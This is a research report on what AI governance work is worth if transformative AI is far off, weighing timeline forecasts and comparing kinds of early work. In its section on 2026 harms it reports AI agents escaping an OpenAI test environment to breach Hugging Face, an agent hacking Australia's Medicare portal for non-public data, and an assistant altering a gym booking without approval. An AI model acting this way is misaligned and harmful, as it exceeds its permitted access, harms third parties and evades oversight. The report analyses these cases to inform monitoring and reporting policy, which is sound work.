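# The value of near-term AI governance work if transformative AI is far off

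## The question, and how far off transformative AI is thought to be

AI governance work is the effort to shape the laws, institutions, company commitments, norms and public attitudes under which people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The field has gone by that name for about ten years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that he did not know what Allan Dafoe was talking about when they first met, at a time when Dafoe was trying to found the field. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their services.

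Many people who work on AI governance expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and they choose their projects accordingly. This report is about what their work is worth if the transformation is instead decades away. It does not argue that the transformation is that far off. Some careful forecasters expect it before the end of this decade, and they have moved their forecasts even earlier in response to the newest evidence.

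AI governance work can involve laws, company commitments, norms and public attitudes. Among laws, the United States' export controls on advanced chips limit what Chinese firms can buy, and so what they can build. Company commitments are promises, usually with no statute behind them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish describes them as part of a "commitment to pacing the frontier" in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Norms are less formal still. One possible norm is that outside reviewers should tell readers when the company under review has removed something. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, follows this norm in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).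 The reviewers say at the start that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and they promise to describe every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Work on public attitudes can take the form of a story, such as *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Their main aim was accurate prediction, but they also hoped to "spark a broad conversation" and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

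### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. Ord suggests some signs of it: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims went astray, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He sets the threshold this high to help with planning, because plans that come to fruition after that point will probably suffer heavy disruption, and most people would want theirs to produce results before it.

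Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but forecasters define the threshold differently. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already qualify. Ord would require more, though he grants that the matter is now debatable. AGI and transformative AI can also arrive at different times. A system might match most professionals years before enough firms adopt it to change the economy, or AI might double the pace of research while still doing some desk jobs badly.

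In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives. Its shape matters as much as its centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, gave a distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". When Ord wrote, that distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Anyone who heard only "2030" would have thought he meant within a year or so of that date. Ord imagines a policy-maker who hears the full distribution and concludes that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary.

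Here a long timeline means arrival about twenty years from now or later, so from roughly 2046.

### How "long" got shorter

Twenty years is now considered a long timeline to advanced AI, but before ChatGPT it was considered short. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that people with "short" timelines then claimed only that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in ten or twenty years. They wanted to start preparing at once because preparations might take that long. People with "long" timelines replied that nothing pointed to very advanced AI in the next thirty years or so, and that attention should go to bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. The burden of proof was on the first group, and Toner cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of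 more than 10% by 2036. By 2025, the forecasts of the industry's leaders and its traditional sceptics all fell between three and twenty years.

Expert surveys were less sceptical than that history might suggest. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI experts for a 2014 paper, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasting model, put her median for transformative AI at about 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reported that her timelines had become considerably shorter. The sharpest change was on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, where the average forecast fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five over a five-year period.

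All this describes people who follow AI closely. A reader who commented on Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described a room full of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon take their jobs. One answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have kept up with AI, or, as the commenter also suggested, AI people may underestimate physics.

### Forecasts in late 2026

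The latest prominent forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy people, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The paper uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

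The panel's median of 2050, as people quote it, is conditional. The Institute first asked how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and the median expert said 80%. If so, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the later 2050s. This is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. On these figures, there is about a two-thirds chance that it happens in 2046 or later, or never.

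Even so, 2050 probably overstates how far off the panel thinks *transformative* AI is. The experts in the same survey gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will rank with that of agriculture or the rise of humans. They evidently think changes on that scale could come without a machine that beats the top tenth of every profession.

Ord gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as his example of a forecaster with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In one reading of the Metaculus forecast for AGI, the median was much earlier, around July 2033, with a long tail of later dates.

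The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, gives the earliest forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is a large assumption because the same forecasters are calling for a pause. If governments or companies did hold development back, these systems could arrive later for reasons unrelated to technical difficulty.

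The group's forecasts have also moved back and forth. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected at the start of 2026 that AI would code autonomously in the early 2030s and that superintelligence would arrive in 2034. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had changed little and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Three months later their forecast was 2027. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing every revision, but a governance project takes years, and one that followed these medians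 would have changed course repeatedly within a single year.

### The evidence behind them

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved the group more than anything else in November. For the report, Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff over some eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic now improves its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the speed-up is 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, though with much uncertainty.

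If AI speeds up AI research, better AI will speed it up further. Forecasters rely on this feedback loop to get from today's coding assistants to the automation of all office work in a year or two. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then tried several methods of extrapolation. One extends the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration, and it still yields a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Most of the other methods give dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

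METR itself gives most of the reasons for caution about the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must largely take its judgement on trust. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any growth compared with it look more impressive. But Infobae reports that METR also thinks the estimate could prove too low if automation spreads to more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck in the coming twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

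The case for later arrival rests mostly on what happens outside the laboratory. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian, according to HotNews.ro, that many people had lengthened their timelines during 2025 as they saw how uneven AI's performance is. He also said that "enormous inertia" in the real world will delay full social change. METR's later findings do not really answer him, because METR measured how fast one company improves its models on clearly specified tasks, while Murray was talking about whether those models cope with messy work and how soon everyone else reorganises around them. Transformative AI is defined by changes in the world, so that reorganisation counts too, and it could still be slow in the 2030s even if laboratories progress very fast in 2027. The main question is whether AI that can do research could also overcome that inertia.

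The expert panel's forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of them fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of. But the panel has underestimated near-term progress. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's forecast of 2050, but it is unclear how much earlier, since software tasks are among the things AI does best and AGI as the panel defines it has to master every desk job.

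### Broad timelines

Ord argues that because experts persistently disagree, one should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates rather than short or long timelines. Informed people from different fields differ so widely that anyone making a narrow forecast would have to give almost no chance that their peers see the question more clearly. Most of those peers also have broad distributions. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

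One can object that disagreement calls for humility only when everyone has the same evidence, and METR's report came out after Ord wrote. The report should probably shift the centre of a distribution like his towards the present. It gives much less reason to rule out far later dates, because if current trends run into an obstacle, nobody knows how long it would take to get past it. Ord's median is 2038 and he places a tenth of his probability more than a century away, so he must put between 10% and 50% on a long timeline. The panel's figures imply a higher probability. Even someone who leans towards the AI Futures Project would need unusual confidence to put the chance of a long timeline near zero.

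### An accounting of value

The value of governance work under such uncertainty has several parts, and arguments about it often go wrong by failing to distinguish them. The following sum, which is original to this report, lists them separately.

Value of an effort = the sum, over all arrival years T, of p(T) × leverage(T)

leverage(T) = B(T) + s(T) × G(T)

The first factor, p(T), is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year T. Together, these probabilities make up a person's timeline. Leverage(T) is the expected good that the effort does if transformative AI arrives in that year. It has two parts, one of which is B(T), the good done before arrival. Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 that makes AI companies submit their models to outside testing. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, B is whatever harm from ordinary AI systems the law has prevented over those twenty-three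 years, and if it never arrives, B is all the good the law does.

The other part is the good done when transformative AI arrives. G(T) is how much the effort would achieve then if its effect had fully survived, and s(T), its persistence, is the share that has survived. By 2050 a later government may have repealed the testing law or left it unenforced, and then s is close to zero however useful the law would have been. G can also be negative, in which case greater persistence means more harm. Ord suggests that by 2035 the chip controls may have backfired by giving China a reason and thirteen years to build up its own chip industry.

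The value of the work if AI is far off is leverage(T) for values of T from about 2046 on, which doesn't depend on p(T). But p(T) matters when someone has to choose a project today without knowing the date. Leverage may well differ between early and late arrival, and one reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that it is higher if AI arrives early.

The sum assumes that the effort does not affect the arrival date, but a successful campaign for a pause would shift p(T) itself. Evaluating such work requires calculating the sum twice, with and without the pause, and counting any good or harm from the delay.

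## What governing present AI systems is worth before transformative AI arrives

The later transformative AI arrives, the longer B, the good done before arrival, has to build up. If the testing law in the example above prevents the same amount of harm every year from the start of 2027, B is two years' worth of prevented harm for arrival at the start of 2029 and twenty-three years' worth for arrival at the start of 2050. If the law instead loses a tenth of its remaining force each year, as enforcement slackens and companies find ways round it, B is 1.9 years' worth for arrival in 2029 and about 9 for arrival in 2050, which is still nearly five times as much. By 2050, though, the law has less than a tenth of its force left and can do little about transformative AI itself. B may therefore be the main reason for governance work on a long timeline. Its size depends on how much harm AI does in the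 meantime and how much of that harm governance can prevent.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe what a long wait might look like. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change the world over decades, and that people and organisations will stay in control of it. New methods come first, then products built on them, then adoption, and different factors limit the speed of each stage. Their main precedent is the electric dynamo, which had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in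 August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That finding is two years old and probably understates use today.

AI can do plenty of harm on this slow path. Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power, and they think these matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is normal. William MacAskill and Finn Moorhouse, who expect much faster change, give a similar list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They describe "grand challenges" that a sudden acceleration of AI would bring, such as new weapons, mechanisms that concentrate power, the lock-in of one group's values, and races that reward the most reckless competitor. Most of these could occur in milder forms without any acceleration. Governments already use AI to watch their opponents, and a few companies control the most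 advanced models. Thirty years of such pressures may also leave a society less able to handle transformative AI, so preventing harm now could also help later.

A list of problems doesn't show how big they are, but some figures exist for security. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. These warnings don't measure losses, and some of the rise may come from closer monitoring by the agency. But AI could plausibly have contributed, because it shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, according to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026).

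Estimates of the size of the harm are mostly expert guesses. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release, summarises the judgements of 64 experts in AI and public policy. They rated the consequences for Australia of bad actors gaining dangerous capabilities through AI as "severe", meaning 200 to 1,000 deaths a year or $2–20 billion in economic harm. The release argues for regulation, which is a reason for some caution.

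Slow adoption offers little protection against this kind of harm, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Attackers can use a new tool without first reorganising a company, so the risk depends on whether they or defenders gain more from it. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, also objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That seems right, but B requires only that the effects be gradual at first.

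Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over non-proliferation as policy. Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm and keep working, and governments can build it by defending hospitals better, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or paying people who report software flaws. Non-proliferation limits who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation delays the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, because publicly available models are only that far behind the best ones. If transformative AI is decades away, a delay of a few months matters very little unless defenders use it to repair something. Kapoor and Narayanan are less convincing on how well defenders will do. In 2025 they held that automatically detecting software flaws tends to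 favour defenders, but a year later they accepted that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

### What could have reduced the harm in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

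In May, agents had already used Artifactory, a store for software components, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In early July, the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI missed several warning signs of this kind and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

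Outside evaluation might have helped most here. An evaluator who saw the logs from May could have pressed OpenAI to isolate its tests better about two months before the breach. A duty to report near misses could have had the same effect. In both cases, the evidence shows that there was something to find, but not that an outsider would have found it or that OpenAI would have listened. A rule requiring companies to test their models before release would not have been enough, since the agents escaped during a test and one of the models involved was still unreleased. The rules would have to cover how companies contain their models during development.

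By then another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody had noticed. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and on 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, first saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

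The direct harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. By comparison, the 2024 breach at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government. A reporting duty could have shortened only the 29 days, and by then the agent had long since copied its files. Earlier reporting would have meant the security hole was repaired sooner, before someone with worse intentions found it. OpenAI needed better monitoring to notice the breach sooner.

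There is some evidence that monitoring and prompt reporting work well together. After OpenAI began monitoring its models in real time during tests, it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This is a single case, and the company described it while under parliamentary scrutiny. But even if the 48 hours ran only from discovery, the comparable delay for Medicare was 29 days.

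The government could have done better too. A prompt email would still have gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day, so a reporting law also needs competent people to handle the reports. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) describes the portal as old. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that, before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs had told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics. A better-maintained portal might have stopped the agent without any AI law.

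The evidence for liability is weaker. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion. But *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that the government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. In theory, a company that pays for the harm it causes has less reason to compete by cutting corners on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor find support for this in the history of meatpacking, steamboats and aviation, and in the decline of the self-driving car company Cruise after it lost its licence, but neither of the 2026 breaches tests the theory.

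Liability can also discourage companies from reporting if they fear prosecution. An Australian parliamentary committee therefore wants to restrict how the authorities can use what companies voluntarily disclose, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman. The government has agreed to explore the idea but has not committed to it.

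Rules for companies like OpenAI would do little about a third case, which ASD (2026) used in August to warn the public. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. A clear rule on who pays when a customer's agent does damage would be more useful here. The harm was trivial, but harms like it could become common as more people use agents, and that use would have decades to grow if transformative AI is far off.

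### Do present and long-term concerns need the same institutions?

If they do, anyone who builds institutions for today's problems is also preparing for transformative AI. Several academics have made similar arguments. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that these labels combine several separate questions, such as how advanced the AI is and how certain its effects are. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why.

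Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think many proposals would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, whistleblower protections, early warning systems and adverse event reporting. The Medicare breach is evidence for their view on reporting. A government office that can receive and understand a report about an agent in a statistics portal could also receive one about a far more capable system that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would also be useful in both situations, provided their skills kept up with the models.

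But an institution that handles present harms well may still be the wrong one for later harms. If Australia had copied data-protection law and required a report only when personal information leaked, nobody would have had to report the Medicare breach. Piper Alderman's lawyers expect Australia's new reporting duty to be broader, and the government's review of the breach recommended considering mandatory reports of misaligned behaviour, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

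Other measures serve only one of the two aims. Australia has yet to settle how AI companies should license Australian copyrighted material for training. This matters to writers and musicians now but has almost no bearing on whether anyone could control a superhuman system. An international agreement to halt the largest training runs, by contrast, would do little about the systems already in use.

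Some measures help with one aim and hinder the other. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack, the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Anyone who cares mainly about present security would take this as a reason to keep such models available. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor concede that releasing models openly might make a superintelligent system harder to control, while the restrictions that could help contain one would concentrate the market. The claim about shared institutions therefore holds for gathering information and building expertise, but it doesn't help decide who should have access to powerful AI.

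### Can the work compete on present harms alone?

If present harms are the justification for governance work, it has to be compared with every other way a donor could reduce harm, such as buying malaria nets. Governments and companies also have their own reasons to prevent AI incidents, and both reacted in 2026. OpenAI tightened its monitoring. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that Australia abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI in December 2025, but within a year the government had promised binding duties for frontier AI companies. It is hard to tell how much charitable funding contributed to these changes.

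The objection also weakens the calculation at the start of this section, because B should include only the good that would not have happened otherwise. If a campaign brings a law forward by one year, B should include one year of prevented harm, whether transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2050. A long timeline multiplies the benefit only where nobody else would have acted.

In an invented example, misuse of AI has a 10% chance each year of costing Australia $2 billion, the bottom of the experts' "severe" range. The expected loss is therefore $200 million a year. A law would prevent 5% of that, or $10 million a year, and a $1 million campaign has a 10% chance of bringing the law forward by a year. The campaign's expected benefit is $1 million, equal to its cost. If the misuse would cost $20 billion instead, the expected benefit would be ten times the campaign's cost. If it would cost $2 billion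 but the law prevented only 0.5% of the expected loss, the benefit would be a tenth of the campaign's cost. Nobody knows these inputs well enough to rule out either result, whereas donors to malaria prevention have much better evidence.

One reply is that most of the money goes elsewhere. Australia gave its AI Safety Institute A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM. It committed A$586.9 million to its cyber security strategy, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights evolving threat*. These sums pay for different things and come from one country, so they are weak evidence on whether the field as a whole is short of money. Companies also spend on safety, but they have less reason to when a failure harms someone else, as one harmed Hugging Face in July.

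Kapoor and Narayanan's more general explanation for neglect is that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many other bodies to act together, while the executive can restrict a few companies on its own. In the United States, even measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. This suggests that useful work remains, but also that much of it will fail, because advocates face the same obstacles as everyone else.

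The better reply to the objection is that most of this work does not have to be justified solely by its value before transformative AI arrives. An incident-reporting office, for example, has some value now and some when transformative AI arrives, and a donor can count both. The objection therefore applies in full only to measures that serve present aims alone, and a donor whose main concern is transformative AI has no special reason to fund those.

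When a measure serves both aims, B reduces how much good it must do through its effect on transformative AI. Suppose the best alternative does 10 units of good per dollar and a reporting law does 6 before transformative AI arrives. The law then needs only 4 more from its effect on transformative AI to match the alternative. But if the law loses a tenth of its force each year, only about 9% is left after twenty-three years. To supply those 4 units, its effect on transformative AI would have to be worth about 45 units at full strength.

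## Which kinds of work gain from being done early

A law that loses a tenth of its force each year is a poor way to prepare for 2050, but other work can gain from an early start, either because people can use it for longer or because it leads to more work later. Toby Ord tried to distinguish these kinds of work in his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster, and AI is Ord's main example. Based on expert forecasts at the time, he was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years. Anyone with a long timeline in 2026 is in much the same position.

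### Ord's five effects

Ord's reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI. She may learn later that another risk mattered more, that regulation was a better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work much easier. Ord thinks that specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Several moderate risks together could reduce the value that much. If each of these four possibilities had an independent 45% chance of making her work useless, only 9% of its expected value would remain, compared with about a quarter if each chance were 30%.

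The other effects favour starting early. Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds more specialists it doesn't need. Self-improvement covers education, better management and political influence. A degree is worth more at 20 than at 50 because the graduate has more years left to use it. Ord includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep, and he thinks it especially important to make an organisation less likely to collapse.

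Work on growth increases the amount of labour available later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord expects more from recruitment, because recruits can recruit others. He thinks a movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, and that an hour spent on recruitment early could well produce a hundred hours of labour later.

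Serial depth is the effect he is least sure of. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, just as builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before finishing the ninth. Research may be like this, which would be a reason to start soon. But the business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concludes that early labour should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with direct work coming later. He thinks labour on growth or course setting could plausibly be ten times as valuable if done now. If both of his multiples apply to the same baseline, an hour of early recruiting is worth a hundred hours of early research. Ord had no data for either number, and he asked for quantitative models. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or gives a movement something concrete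 to unite around. These exceptions could cover much direct work, because it is hard to recruit people to a field that has produced nothing.

### Five governance tasks

Drafting a bill suffers most from nearsightedness, because a bill has to define what it regulates. In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network behind them. Someone writing rules back then for the AI of 2026 would hardly have known what to define. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people understand it least. Serial depth favours starting early, since a bill needs consultation, votes, detailed regulations and people to enforce it, but those stages take years rather than decades. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, they are a reason to start in the 2030s or early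 2040s, and a bill drafted today has to be justified mostly by the harm it prevents before then.

Training officials depends less on foreseeing how the technology will develop. The ability to question a company's engineers, or to tell a serious incident report from a trivial one, will still be useful after the technology changes. But if a tenth of the trained officials leave government each year, only 12% will remain after twenty years. A single course in 2026 will therefore be of little use in 2046 unless its graduates train their successors. A permanent training programme would do better, but it would need funding every year.

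An institute founded early can grow over time, and its staff can change topics as they learn more, provided the founders don't tie it to one policy. It can also give people time to think about problems that nobody solves quickly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the bombers in half and leaving the halves apart on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ord says that many people who dismiss verification of an AI treaty as impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it. His example supports starting early, although an institute may have a good answer for years before anyone wants it. Ord adds that the bomber idea became usable only once both governments were willing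 to destroy weapons they had already built.

Supporting junior politicians gains the most from an early start, because the steps in a political career have to happen in order. A councillor usually needs to win a seat in parliament, then a committee post and then a ministry, which can easily take twenty years. Political influence is also useful whatever form AI takes. But most junior politicians never become ministers. If one supported politician in fifty holds an important post when transformative AI arrives, that one has to justify the cost of supporting all fifty. Ord also says it is very hard to know which party will govern the United States by the middle or late 2030s. It therefore makes sense to spread support across parties.

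A book can both recruit people and change what they work on. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people working on the biggest risks now tell him that it inspired them to do so. These reports come from the author and from readers who sought him out, so they are weak evidence about the average book, but they do show that the right book can help the field grow. A book about how societies handle dangerous technologies will also stay relevant longer than one about this year's models.

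### Direct work when the date is uncertain

If people put off direct work and AI arrives early, the work won't be done in time. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses a simple model of this problem to compare work aimed at human-level AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at human-level AI arriving in twenty to seventy years.

The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. In that case, Cotton-Barratt argues, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it, so each doubling adds the same amount. One more researcher-year then does ten times as much good on top of 100 as on top of 1,000. If AI comes later, more people will have had more time to work on the problem, and an extra year of work today will matter less. The comparison comes to

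value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n measures how well people can aim today's work at that case, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra direct work aimed at early arrival therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though they thought later arrival was four to five times as likely.

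That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that a 1% increase in all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The ratio of past work on the two problems, with a median estimate of 3, then replaces the second and third terms. The result is 0.66, so work for later arrival is about 50% more valuable than work for earlier arrival. He expects the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates behind them varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for r(L)/r(S)), and different people's numbers can support opposite conclusions.

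Forecasts have changed since 2015. A rough calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a one in three chance of AGI by 2046 and a 47% chance between then and 2100, which makes the first term about 0.7. If the other medians are left unchanged, the two models give results of 10.5 and 2.1, both of which favour work aimed at early arrival. But the other medians must have changed too, because far more people now work on early arrival than in 2015, and this lowers both results by an unknown amount.

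If the timeline is long, the kind of work the models favour matters more than these totals. Work aimed at a later arrival of transformative AI does well only when it attracts more work, so Cotton-Barratt thinks people should design it largely for that purpose. He agrees with Ord on this, but adds a reason to do some direct work now, as a hedge.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* shows what happens without such a hedge. It models spending, and in reply to a comment its author adapted the model to labour, though without being sure the adaptation was correct. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs, capacity building returns 20% a year and the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan under the adapted model is to do nothing but capacity building until 2050. This is less strange than it looks, because a hundredfold increase at 20% a year takes about 25 years.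 But since 2050 is only the median date, in half of all cases AGI would arrive before anyone had done any direct work, and it is doubtful that a field could keep recruiting for decades on that basis.

### Projects that take five years or more

Ord returned to the subject in his 2026 Forethought essay, which lists projects that take years to pay off, including founding a field or an organisation, building a movement, finishing a PhD, rising through a government department and training students in AI governance. Over three years, most of these do less good than quicker options. Ord thinks people who work on transformative AI probably undervalue these slower projects.

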